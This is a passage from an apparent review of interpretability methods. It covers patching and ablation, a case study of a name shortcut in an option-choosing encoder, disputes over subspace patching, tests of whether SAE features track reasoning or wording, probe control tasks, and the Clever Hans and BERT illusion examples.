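| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

If C needs both A and B, the sufficiency test misses A because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, the necessity test misses A because B still supplies what C needs.

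Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the prediction, so all of them are necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient, because its clean value already reflects both words. A late component can therefore pass the sufficiency test even though the behaviour normally depends on earlier ones.

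### Where Laya reads an option's name

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applies all three methods to Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that answers questions about a text by choosing among options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the state at its marker. Developers state their rules in the descriptions, so they would expect the descriptions to determine the choice.

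The swap test checks this by moving every name to the next option's description. Suppose a customer complains about an invoice. The description that fits the complaint now has the name "other", and the name "billing" belongs to the description of technical problems. If the model picks "billing", it has followed the name. The shortcut rate is the share of questions on which this happens. Khan and colleagues measured it on 951 questions for the released model and two versions that they had trained further:

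| Version of Laya | Correct with original names | Follows the name after the swap | Follows the description after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9% | 52.7% | 29.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 58.8% | 33.1% |
| Fine-tuned with randomised names | 87.5% | 10.9% | 82.0% |

The last version was also trained on questions with renamed options. Replacing names with letters, numbers or random strings alone left the shortcut rate at 51.6%, while moving names onto the wrong descriptions reduced it to 6.8%. Moving names this way closely resembles the swap test itself, but the version trained on all the kinds of renaming also followed the name on only 2.6% of questions when the names moved in patterns not included in its training.

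To find where the fine-tuned model reads the names, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to different parts of the input. They did this in groups of four of the model's 28 layers, on a sample of 320 questions. These are the results for layers 14 to 17:

| What the markers could not read | Follows the name after the swap | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 66.9% | 90.3% |
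| Their own option's name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Their own option's description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| The question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| The other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| The text | 67.5% | 90.3% |

The last three rows are controls. They would also have changed if blocking just any attention in these layers disturbed the shortcut. Khan and colleagues also chose components using two sets of options and tested them on two other sets, where blocking the names reduced the shortcut rate from 75.0% to 19.4%.

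The steady accuracy of 90% shows that the knockout did not damage the model generally. Names could still play a part in ordinary questions, where the name and the description point to the same option and either is usually enough. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, the model was still correct on 83.8% of the 951 questions. Also blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 61.5%. Guessing would give about 25%, so some information about the names still got through.

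The result for the text also needs careful interpretation. Accuracy stayed at 90.3% even when Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to the text in all 28 layers. The model needs the complaint to identify which department should handle it, so the information must have reached the markers indirectly, for example through the tokens of the descriptions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which used attention knockout to study how models recall facts, acknowledges the related problem that blocking attention between two positions at one layer does not remove information that passed between them in earlier layers.

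In their patching experiment, Khan and colleagues copied states from the run with original names into the run with swapped names and measured how much of the correct option's lead this restored. Copying the marker states restored 4% of it at layer 12 and 90% at layer 16, on the sets of options used for choosing components. Copying the states of the name tokens restored 93% at layer 12, 56% at layer 16 and almost nothing by layer 24. Late marker states would be sufficient in any case, since the model computes its scores from them. The layer at which they became sufficient is more informative, and it falls inside the range that the knockout had identified.

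The knockout also showed that training with randomised names had not removed the shortcut. Blocking the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised that version's shortcut rate from 11.2% to 55.9%. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model still reads the names but that the descriptions normally outweigh them. A test with the descriptions deleted supports this. The same version answered 83.0% of questions correctly, but only 24.8% when the markers could not attend to the names in those four layers. The swap test alone could not have distinguished such a model from one that ignores names.

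### Attention compared with interventions

The debate about attention weights mostly concerned whether they agree with other measures of importance. Khan and colleagues compared the weights with the effects of interventions. For each group of four layers, they measured the attention from the markers to their own names and how much blocking it reduced the shortcut rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73. For individual heads, the correlation between attention to names and the effect of ablating the head was 0.01.

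Of the two heads with the largest effects, one gave 71.8% of its attention to the names and the other gave almost none, yet ablating either reduced the name's lead over the correct option by nearly 4 logits. The head that gave names the most attention, 74.8%, was not among the 20 with the largest effects. Someone choosing heads from attention maps would have found roughly the right layers but the wrong heads.

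The correlations for layers and heads are less comparable than they appear. For layers, Khan and colleagues correlated attention to names with the effect of blocking exactly that attention. For heads, they correlated it with the effect of replacing the head's whole output, which includes whatever else the head does. Blocking attention to names in one head at a time would have matched the layer test more closely. The correlation for layers is also uncertain because it is based on 13 overlapping groups.

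No small set of heads accounted for the shortcut. Ablating the ten heads with the largest effects reduced the shortcut rate only from 75.0% to 66.9% on held-out option sets. Ablating the top 80 reduced it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names also fell to 41.9%, so those heads do more than read names.

Khan and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 9 of the 12 failed. They expected the model to process the names early, so that blocking them in layers 0 to 7 would reduce the shortcut rate by at least 15 points, but it fell by at most 0.6 points. They also expected the top ten heads to account for at least half of the total effect of all the heads that favour the name, but those ten accounted for 29%. Some predictions failed more narrowly, such as a correlation of 0.51 where they had predicted at least 0.6. No third party time-stamped the predictions,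 but researchers have little reason to invent failures. The failures don't undermine the measurements, but they suggest that even well-informed guesses about where a model does something need to be tested.

The findings may not hold for other models or for real documents. Khan and colleagues studied only one architecture. One language model wrote and labelled all the questions, which used only four sets of options and averaged 101 tokens. In most of Laya's layers, a token can attend to only the 64 tokens on either side of it, so information may move through the model differently in longer texts.

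### Suppressing attention to evidence in an image

In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, rely on the parts of an image that support the answer. They compared DAPO, a training method that rewards correct answers, with their own method, EASE, which also trains the model to direct its attention to annotated evidence regions as it writes an answer.

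The trained models gave more attention to those regions, but that alone doesn't show that they used them more. Hu and colleagues therefore tested two interventions on 1,000 new examples. One masked the evidence in the image, and its control masked a region of the same size and shape elsewhere. The other left the image unchanged and suppressed attention to the evidence at the layer that EASE trains, and its control suppressed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the image.

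| Intervention | Accuracy with DAPO | Accuracy with EASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| Evidence masked | 19.6% | 10.9% |
| Matched region masked | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| Attention to evidence suppressed | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Equal attention suppressed elsewhere | 77.6% | 80.5% |

Suppressing attention to the evidence lowered the EASE model's accuracy by 7.9 points. In the control, suppressing the same amount of attention elsewhere lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, so only the gap of 6.1 points is specific to the evidence. The corresponding gap for DAPO was 2.8 points. For masking, the gaps were 65.2 points for EASE and 53.8 for DAPO.

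The matched control makes each gap more informative, but the two models still aren't fully comparable. EASE trains a model to give the evidence more attention, so suppressing that attention probably removed more from the EASE model than from the DAPO model. Part of the larger gap may therefore reflect a stronger intervention. Hu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and a gap of 2.8 points is small for 1,000 examples.

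Masking the evidence had a far larger effect than suppressing attention to it at this one layer, which suggests that most of the information can reach the answer through other layers. Hu and colleagues therefore do not treat attention at this layer as a complete causal explanation of how the model uses the image.

### Backup heads, unnatural states and the choice of metric

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, so it can underestimate what the component does in an ordinary run if another one takes over. Researchers found an example in GPT-2 using sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one of them, backup heads that normally contribute little start doing the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in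 which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally added 2 logits to the right answer, ablating it would then lower the logit by only 0.6.

Interventions can also put a model into internal states that it never reaches on real text, just as deleting words can give it inputs unlike real text. Zero ablation is particularly prone to this. Patching is usually less so because the replacement comes from a real run. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a clean state can still be incompatible with the corrupted context around it. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new kinds of prompts, and control patches that copy unrelated states.

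An intervention that doesn't change a model's behavior may have been too weak. Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the marker states which option had the correct name, and erased the direction the classifier used. The shortcut rate did not change, but the edit shifted the name's lead by only 0.11 logits on average, while erasing a random direction shifted it by 0.20. They rightly drew no conclusion about whether the model uses that direction.

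The result also depends on the metric. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how likely the token already was. Accuracy changes only if the effect is large enough to change the answer. In Laya, ablating one head reduced the name's lead by 2.18 logits and the shortcut rate by 1.2 percentage points, or one answer out of 80. Ablating another head reduced the lead by a similar amount, 2.06 logits, but reduced the shortcut rate by 6.2 points, or five answers.

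Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure an intervention's effect by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. However, an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately can also increase this difference by making the wrong answer less likely, so they advise checking each logit separately.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers often want to know whether a model represents something, such as the order of two names, along one direction of its internal state. They can test this by patching only that direction. If $h$ is the state in the current run, $h'$ is the state in the other run and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new state is

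$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use the direction. Its example is a network that turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as $2h_2 + h_3$, so the output equals $x$. The first entry, $h_1$, never affects the output, and the second, $h_2$, is always 0.

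Patching a run with $x = 1$ from a run with $x = 5$, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch moves information from the first entry, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally inactive. The third entry, which carries the input in ordinary runs, does not change.

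Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on the sentences about John and Mary. They searched one feedforward block for a direction that represents which name came first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching the block's entire state increased the preference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, which reversed it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar removal. They concluded that the feedforward direction was misleading and the residual stream direction was faithful to the model's computation.

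Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the removal test would also reject the third entry of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Removing the part of that entry's direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector has only 20% of the original effect.

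The 20% arises because the formula for patching requires a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale theirs. Rescaling restores the patch's full effect. But it does the same for the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The output depends on only one combination of the three entries, and both directions reduce to it. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output depends on 768 directions out of 3,072 and the two results differed widely.

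Wu and colleagues also object to the metric. Patching the direction in the feedforward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a single one that shifts the preference by almost half is significant. Their second experiment, which changed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is easier to criticise because they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues doubt that a direction fitted this way would work for any other pair.

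Both sides accept that patching the direction changes the model's preference. This supports a claim about the patch, which fits Joshi and colleagues' view that an intervention shows its effect on a chosen metric over a set of prompts but does not identify a unique mechanism. The two sides disagree about whether the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. Patching the whole block has only a small effect, which suggests that it does not, but the effect could also be small because two directions inside the block cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues concede this, and also that they have no definition of the true explanation to compare with. Their most telling evidence comes from a control in which they replaced the block's weights with random ones and could still find a direction that changed the model's preference, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore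 poor evidence that the block learned to represent the order of the names.

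## Tests of whether a model responds to meaning or to wording

An intervention can show that part of a model affects the output, but that part may still respond only to particular words. A claim of semantic focus therefore needs its own tests. The response, which could be an output or the activity of a single feature, has to meet three conditions:

- It appears when the meaning is present.
- It stays when a paraphrase expresses the same meaning in other words.
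- It does not appear when the usual words are present without the meaning.

Suppose researchers suspect that a feature represents step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning texts often contain the phrase "First, I need to", so there are four kinds of text to check:

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | "First, I need to work out how many stamps Lily has left." | "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." |
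| No reasoning | "First, I need to wipe the table." | "The museum is closed on Mondays." |

A feature for reasoning should be active in the top row, and a feature for the phrase should be active in the left column. These predictions differ only in the top right and bottom left cells, so only texts from those cells can distinguish the two kinds of feature. The texts that activate a feature most strongly usually come from the top left cell, because reasoning and its stock phrases tend to occur together. A list of these texts can't include a paraphrase on which the feature stayed inactive. A typical heatmap shows a single text, usually also from the top left cell.

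Comparing reasoning texts with ordinary texts adds only the bottom right cell. Let $r(m, c)$ be the average response, where $m$ is 1 if the meaning is present and $c$ is 1 if the cue words are present. The comparison measures

$$r(1,1) - r(0,0) = \big[r(1,1) - r(0,1)\big] + \big[r(0,1) - r(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding the meaning when the cue is already present, and the second is the effect of the cue alone. Without texts from the bottom left cell, nobody can tell how much each effect contributes to the difference.

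### Testing features for reasoning

The example with the stamps and the table is based on a feature described in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The feature's activation was about 677 on both arithmetic and descriptions of wiping a table, as long as the text contained "First, I need to".

Other researchers had reported SAE features for reasoning. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* selected features that were active around words associated with human reasoning. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning into runs in which it did not, which raised the log-probability of the answer.

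Ma and colleagues began with the usual contrast between written reasoning and general text. They took 1,000 passages of each, up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100 as candidates. They ran 14 main configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and eight more with other models or ranking methods.

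To test whether words alone could activate a candidate, they found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted them into general text. Most versions of the test added three tokens to a passage, and others added short sequences. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each candidate by the largest effect:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Threshold | Share of candidates in the 14 main configurations |
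|---|---|---|
| Large | $d$ of at least 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 23% to 66% |
| Medium | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8, $p$ < 0.01 | 6% to 16% |
| Small | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5, $p$ < 0.05 | 14% to 25% |
| Negligible | $d$ below 0.2, or $p$ of 0.05 or more | 10% to 55% |

Here $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if the tokens had no effect. Adding up the first three rows for each configuration gives the paper's main result, that inserting a few tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates. This range covers only the 14 main configurations, although the abstract attributes it to all 22. Across all 22, the range is 43% to 96%. If only large effects count, it is 1% to 66%, with the lowest figures from the smaller and older Gemma 2 models.

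Even when inserted tokens had a large effect on a feature, they may have activated it less strongly than real reasoning did. In the main configuration that was least sensitive to inserted tokens, the median feature's activity rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning texts. The average over all candidate features rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts, but a few very active features dominate these averages.

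Some candidate features hardly responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues sampled up to 20 of these per configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activity exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind.

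None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any in the other eight configurations. One feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step instructions. It was active on a text about packing china but not on a paraphrase of a calculation about time.

### Why sparsity favours fixed cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. They model the internal state during reasoning as

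$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ varies randomly and evenly across $k-1$ other directions, and represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. Its average squared length is 1. The sparse code consists of the activities $z_j$ that minimise

$$\Big\|h - \sum_j z_j v_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in reproducing the state, and the second penalises activity. Because the directions are at right angles, the solution for each activity is the state's component along that direction, moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or exactly zero if the component's magnitude is less than $\lambda/2$.

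Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so that every component shrinks by 0.2. The cue's component goes from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. If the variation covers four directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and on average the code keeps about half of their total squared size. If it covers 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1 and most become zero, so the code keeps only about 1%. The theorem gives a general upper limit on the squared size that the code keeps from the variation:

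$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, while the cue's loss stays the same.

In their model, Ma and colleagues assume that reasoning has no fixed direction of its own. If every reasoning state also had a large component along one shared direction, the code would keep that component as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours whatever stays constant, but not that only wording stays constant. Ma and colleagues offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

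### How far the negative result goes

The injection results are good evidence that a feature is not necessarily a reasoning feature just because it activates more strongly on reasoning text than on ordinary text. The finding that no feature passed is harder to interpret, because Ma and colleagues report no positive control, such as the same procedure run on a feature known to respond to meaning or an artificial one built to do so. If such a feature also failed, the criteria would be too strict to be informative.

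The criteria are strict. Gemini could write up to 50 paraphrases per feature and needed only three successes, so a feature that stayed active on 94% of them could still fail. But 75% of the 153 features in the paper's table of search lengths failed within two rounds, which means that at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind succeeded. Gemini wrote these texts to make the features fail, so the failure rate on ordinary text could be far lower.

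Gemini also made the final classifications, and some of its counterexamples are debatable. In one text that was supposed to contain no reasoning, a speaker plans how to find out whether a car's tyres are properly inflated, which many people would call reasoning. Another feature was active when speakers said what they needed or intended to do, whether they were explaining fractions or arranging to visit a friend. That feature does not represent reasoning, but it might represent intention, which is also a meaning, so failing the test for reasoning does not prove that a feature responds only to wording.

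The injection test also has a gap, because Ma and colleagues do not report inserting randomly chosen tokens for comparison. Any inserted token disrupts a passage, which could raise the activity of some features. This disruption probably does not explain most of the large effects, but it could explain some of the small ones.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. They say that information about reasoning could be distributed across many features, and that one feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it. Their injection test would classify such a mixed feature as driven by tokens. The results also don't show whether the models reason, since a model could work through a problem correctly without any single feature that is active whenever it does so.

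In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified each of three candidate features in turn and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. The abstract reports "minimal changes", but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. The last figure is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the features represent. The paper also doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because a feature activated by wording can still affect an answer.

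### Control tasks and word embeddings

Researchers were testing interpretability methods on meaningless labels before SAEs became popular. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal states. A control task gives each word a random label, so that "river" might always be labelled 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A high score shows that the probe can memorise each word's label. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 92% accuracy and random labels with 90%, the first result is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

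Recent papers still use variants of this control. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) includes a test on randomly permuted embeddings, and *What are They Thinking?* (2026) lists training on randomised data and giving the probe fewer parameters, which limits what it can learn.

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) applied several such controls to claims about word embeddings. Researchers have often trained a model to predict a word's properties from its embedding and taken success as evidence that the embedding contains those properties. Herasimchyk and colleagues trained such models on BERT's input embeddings, using three datasets. The McRae dataset lists properties that people gave for 541 things, such as "bird" for "raven", and the Buchanan dataset does the same for over 4,000 words. The Binder dataset contains ratings of how strongly words relate to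 qualities such as taste or brightness.

Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated these results in *LLMs Explain't*, the paper that also examined attention maps of scrambled text:

| What the method had to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties, from BERT embeddings | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties, from the properties themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled properties, from BERT embeddings | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
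| Shuffled properties, from the shuffled properties themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers, from BERT embeddings | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first two columns are F1 scores for the ten properties the method ranked most likely, and the last is a rank correlation. The second row is a ceiling because the method gets the answers as input. The ceiling is low for McRae mainly because 67% of the properties belong to only one word, so the method can't learn them from other words. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible, and a low score on such a dataset may reflect the dataset more than the embeddings.

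Abdelhalim and colleagues write that shuffled properties reached "nearly the same scores" as real ones. Their table contradicts this, since shuffled properties scored 0.10 on one dataset and real ones scored 0.25, with similar gaps on the other two datasets. *Prediction is not Explanation* more accurately describes random features as predictable "to some degree".

Sparsity, meaning that each word has only a few of the possible properties, can't fully explain the score of 0.10, though both papers attribute the score to it. If every word had received about 13 properties drawn evenly from all 2,526, no method could expect a score much above 0.005 on new words. The shuffle probably left common properties more common than rare ones, so a method could get some right by guessing the common ones for every word. If so, a method can score 0.10 while ignoring the embedding, and the other 0.15 depends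 on which word it is.

In another test, the researchers replaced only the category relations. For "raven", they might replace "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" with "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building". The score fell from 0.25 to 0.23, which they took as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning. But all the other properties were still correct, so the score could fall only a little. A better test would have scored the category relations separately, to show whether the method could predict "bird" for a raven more easily than "musical instrument".

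The strongest evidence against the usual interpretation comes from the Binder dataset. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the quality, the rank correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.74 for the real ratings. A method could achieve much of this correlation by predicting a similar ranking for every word, since the names of the qualities always have the same lengths. Whether or not this explains the result, a high rank correlation on this dataset is poor evidence that embeddings contain the rated qualities.

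Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the dataset were still its neighbours in the predictions. This measure separated real from meaningless data much better. On Binder, the share was 56% for real ratings, 30% for length differences, and 19% for both shuffled ratings and random numbers. They conclude that the method recovers which words are similar but not the properties that make them similar. Similarity is still information about meaning, so the result counts against claims about specific properties but not against all semantic content.

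### Same words, different meaning

Contrast sets and word-order tests, which became common around 2020, rely mainly on a model's answers. A contrast set makes small edits that change the correct answer, such as turning "the red car hit the blue van" into "the blue car hit the red van" before asking about the car's colour. A word-order test shuffles the words. If the question depends on word order and the model's answer stays the same, the model probably did not use the order. A related test moved Laya's option names onto the wrong descriptions, so that the name and the meaning pointed to different answers.

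*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this idea to internal states. Even models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together struggled when a small edit changed an attribute or relation but left most of the words in place. These failures peaked in the middle layers, where a linear probe had the most difficulty identifying the original token. Wording can therefore influence a state even when a simple probe can't recover the word from it. This weakens the argument in *LLMs Explain't* that states in deeper layers have lost their connection to individual words.

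*Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In one example, a question's internal state had a similarity of 0.98 to that of a paraphrase and 0.93 to that of a nearly identical question about a different entity. Paraphrases were also more similar across the paper's test data. The two findings are compatible, since replacing the entity may change a state more than swapping two colours does.

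Words with several senses provide another test because their spelling stays the same while their meaning changes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined SAE features in GPT-2 and found that 18% to 32% of the active features in each layer did not distinguish between senses of the same word, which implies that most did by this measure. An SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same result. One feature was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" but was active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too many for that description.

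### Responses that survive the controls

Some studies report responses that persist without the usual wording. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) selected SAE features for personality traits and then had a language model paraphrase the 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The features still met the study's selection thresholds. This supports the second condition, stability under paraphrase, but testing the third requires texts that contain words typical of a trait without describing it. A paraphrase can also keep much of the vocabulary associated with a trait, for example by replacing "lively" with "energetic".

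*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) deals with this problem by removing emotion words altogether. The dataset has 192 short stories that convey an emotion only through events, each with a matched neutral version. In one story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother is only a co-signatory. In an earlier set of 96 such stories, probes on six models separated emotional from neutral versions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen emotional story scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy in identifying which of eight emotions a story conveyed was 1% to 7% lower than for texts with emotion words.

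The probes could still have relied on particular words, though not on ones such as "furious". VADER, a program that rates sentiment from a word list, also separated the stories in the larger dataset from their neutral versions, with a result corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.69. Keeman found that VADER was responding to words such as "death" and "wrong", which describe the situation rather than the emotion.

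Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows how much such words can reveal. He represented each text by the average of its static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur together. A word has the same vector in every context, and the average ignores word order. On stories written to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it, the averages reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears.

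Removing the obvious cue words is therefore not enough to put a text in the "without the phrase" column, because other words may carry the same association. Static vectors are a useful baseline for detecting such associations, but Keeman's checks did not include them. Barenholtz treats his results as a lower limit on what word associations can achieve, not as proof that language models use nothing else. Language models did considerably better on several tests. For example, probes on Llama-2 had explained about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, while static vectors explained 50% to 59%.

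*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' internal states predict the steps in their written mathematical reasoning better than the wording does. GPT-5 labelled each passage of reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, splitting a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. Probes then predicted the labels from the internal states. For Qwen3-8B, the probes' average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two classifiers that used only word counts and 0.718 for one that used only the passage's position. The probes' advantage over word counts, 0.088 for Qwen3-8B, was similar for a Gemma model but only 0.041 for Qwen2.5-7B.

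Another test used passages containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, which should mislead a detector of cue words. The AUROC was still 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the middle layers, the same token's state also tended to vary with the surrounding operation. Probes trained on correct solutions still recognised operations that contained factual errors, with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.971 for similar passages without errors. The signal therefore depends more on the kind of step than on whether the step is correct.

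These results are compatible with the failure of Ma and colleagues' candidates. Jeong and colleagues used the whole internal state, so their probes could combine information that no single SAE feature contains. However, word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order and context. The internal states also include information from earlier in the solution, which can help predict the next step even if the passage is ambiguous. When the researchers blocked attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for the operation weakened.

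GPT-5's labels are also imperfect. They matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages, and some may reflect wording because GPT-5 assigned them by reading the text. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether changing the signal would change the model's next step. Their evidence suggests that the model contains information about the operation beyond what word counts reveal, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

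## What people can and cannot learn by looking at examples

Researchers can use paraphrases, planted cues and interventions only to test an explanation that someone has already thought of. They often get their explanations by looking at individual cases, and this has revealed problems nobody was looking for.

### A source tag in photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two accurate image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They made heatmaps by passing each classifier's output backwards to the pixels, so that the pixels' scores added up to the output. On a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained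 a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs to check what the heatmaps suggested. Cutting out the tag clearly weakened the older model's prediction of "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, but the researchers needed the heatmap to know what to edit.

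The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes of picture. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. On photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers found this with a program that groups similar heatmaps, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. For the older model's horse pictures, the program found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person still has to interpret the groups, but an uncommon strategy is harder to overlook when it has its own group.

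The same paper also has an example of readers adding meaning that heatmaps don't contain. As a network learned to play the video game Breakout, its heatmaps increasingly highlighted the tunnels at the sides of the brick wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the heatmaps from one game made it evident that the network "purposely wants to build a tunnel". The network did dig tunnels, but pixel scores can't show that it did so on purpose. Plain gradients on the same kind of network did not highlight the tunnels, so someone who saw only those maps would have had no reason to mention them.

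### The BERT illusion

Researchers often interpret a part of a model by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the interpretation can depend on the texts available. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets and recorded its final state for each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They called each entry in the list a neuron and read the ten sentences with the highest values for it.

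In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets could have given the neuron a clear and confident label.

If $v$ is the direction of interest and $S$ is the set of sentences, the top sentence is

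$$\arg\max_{x \in S}\, \langle x, v\rangle$$

where $x$ is a sentence's state. The answer depends on $S$ as much as on $v$. To measure how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked pairs of annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
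|---|---|---|---|
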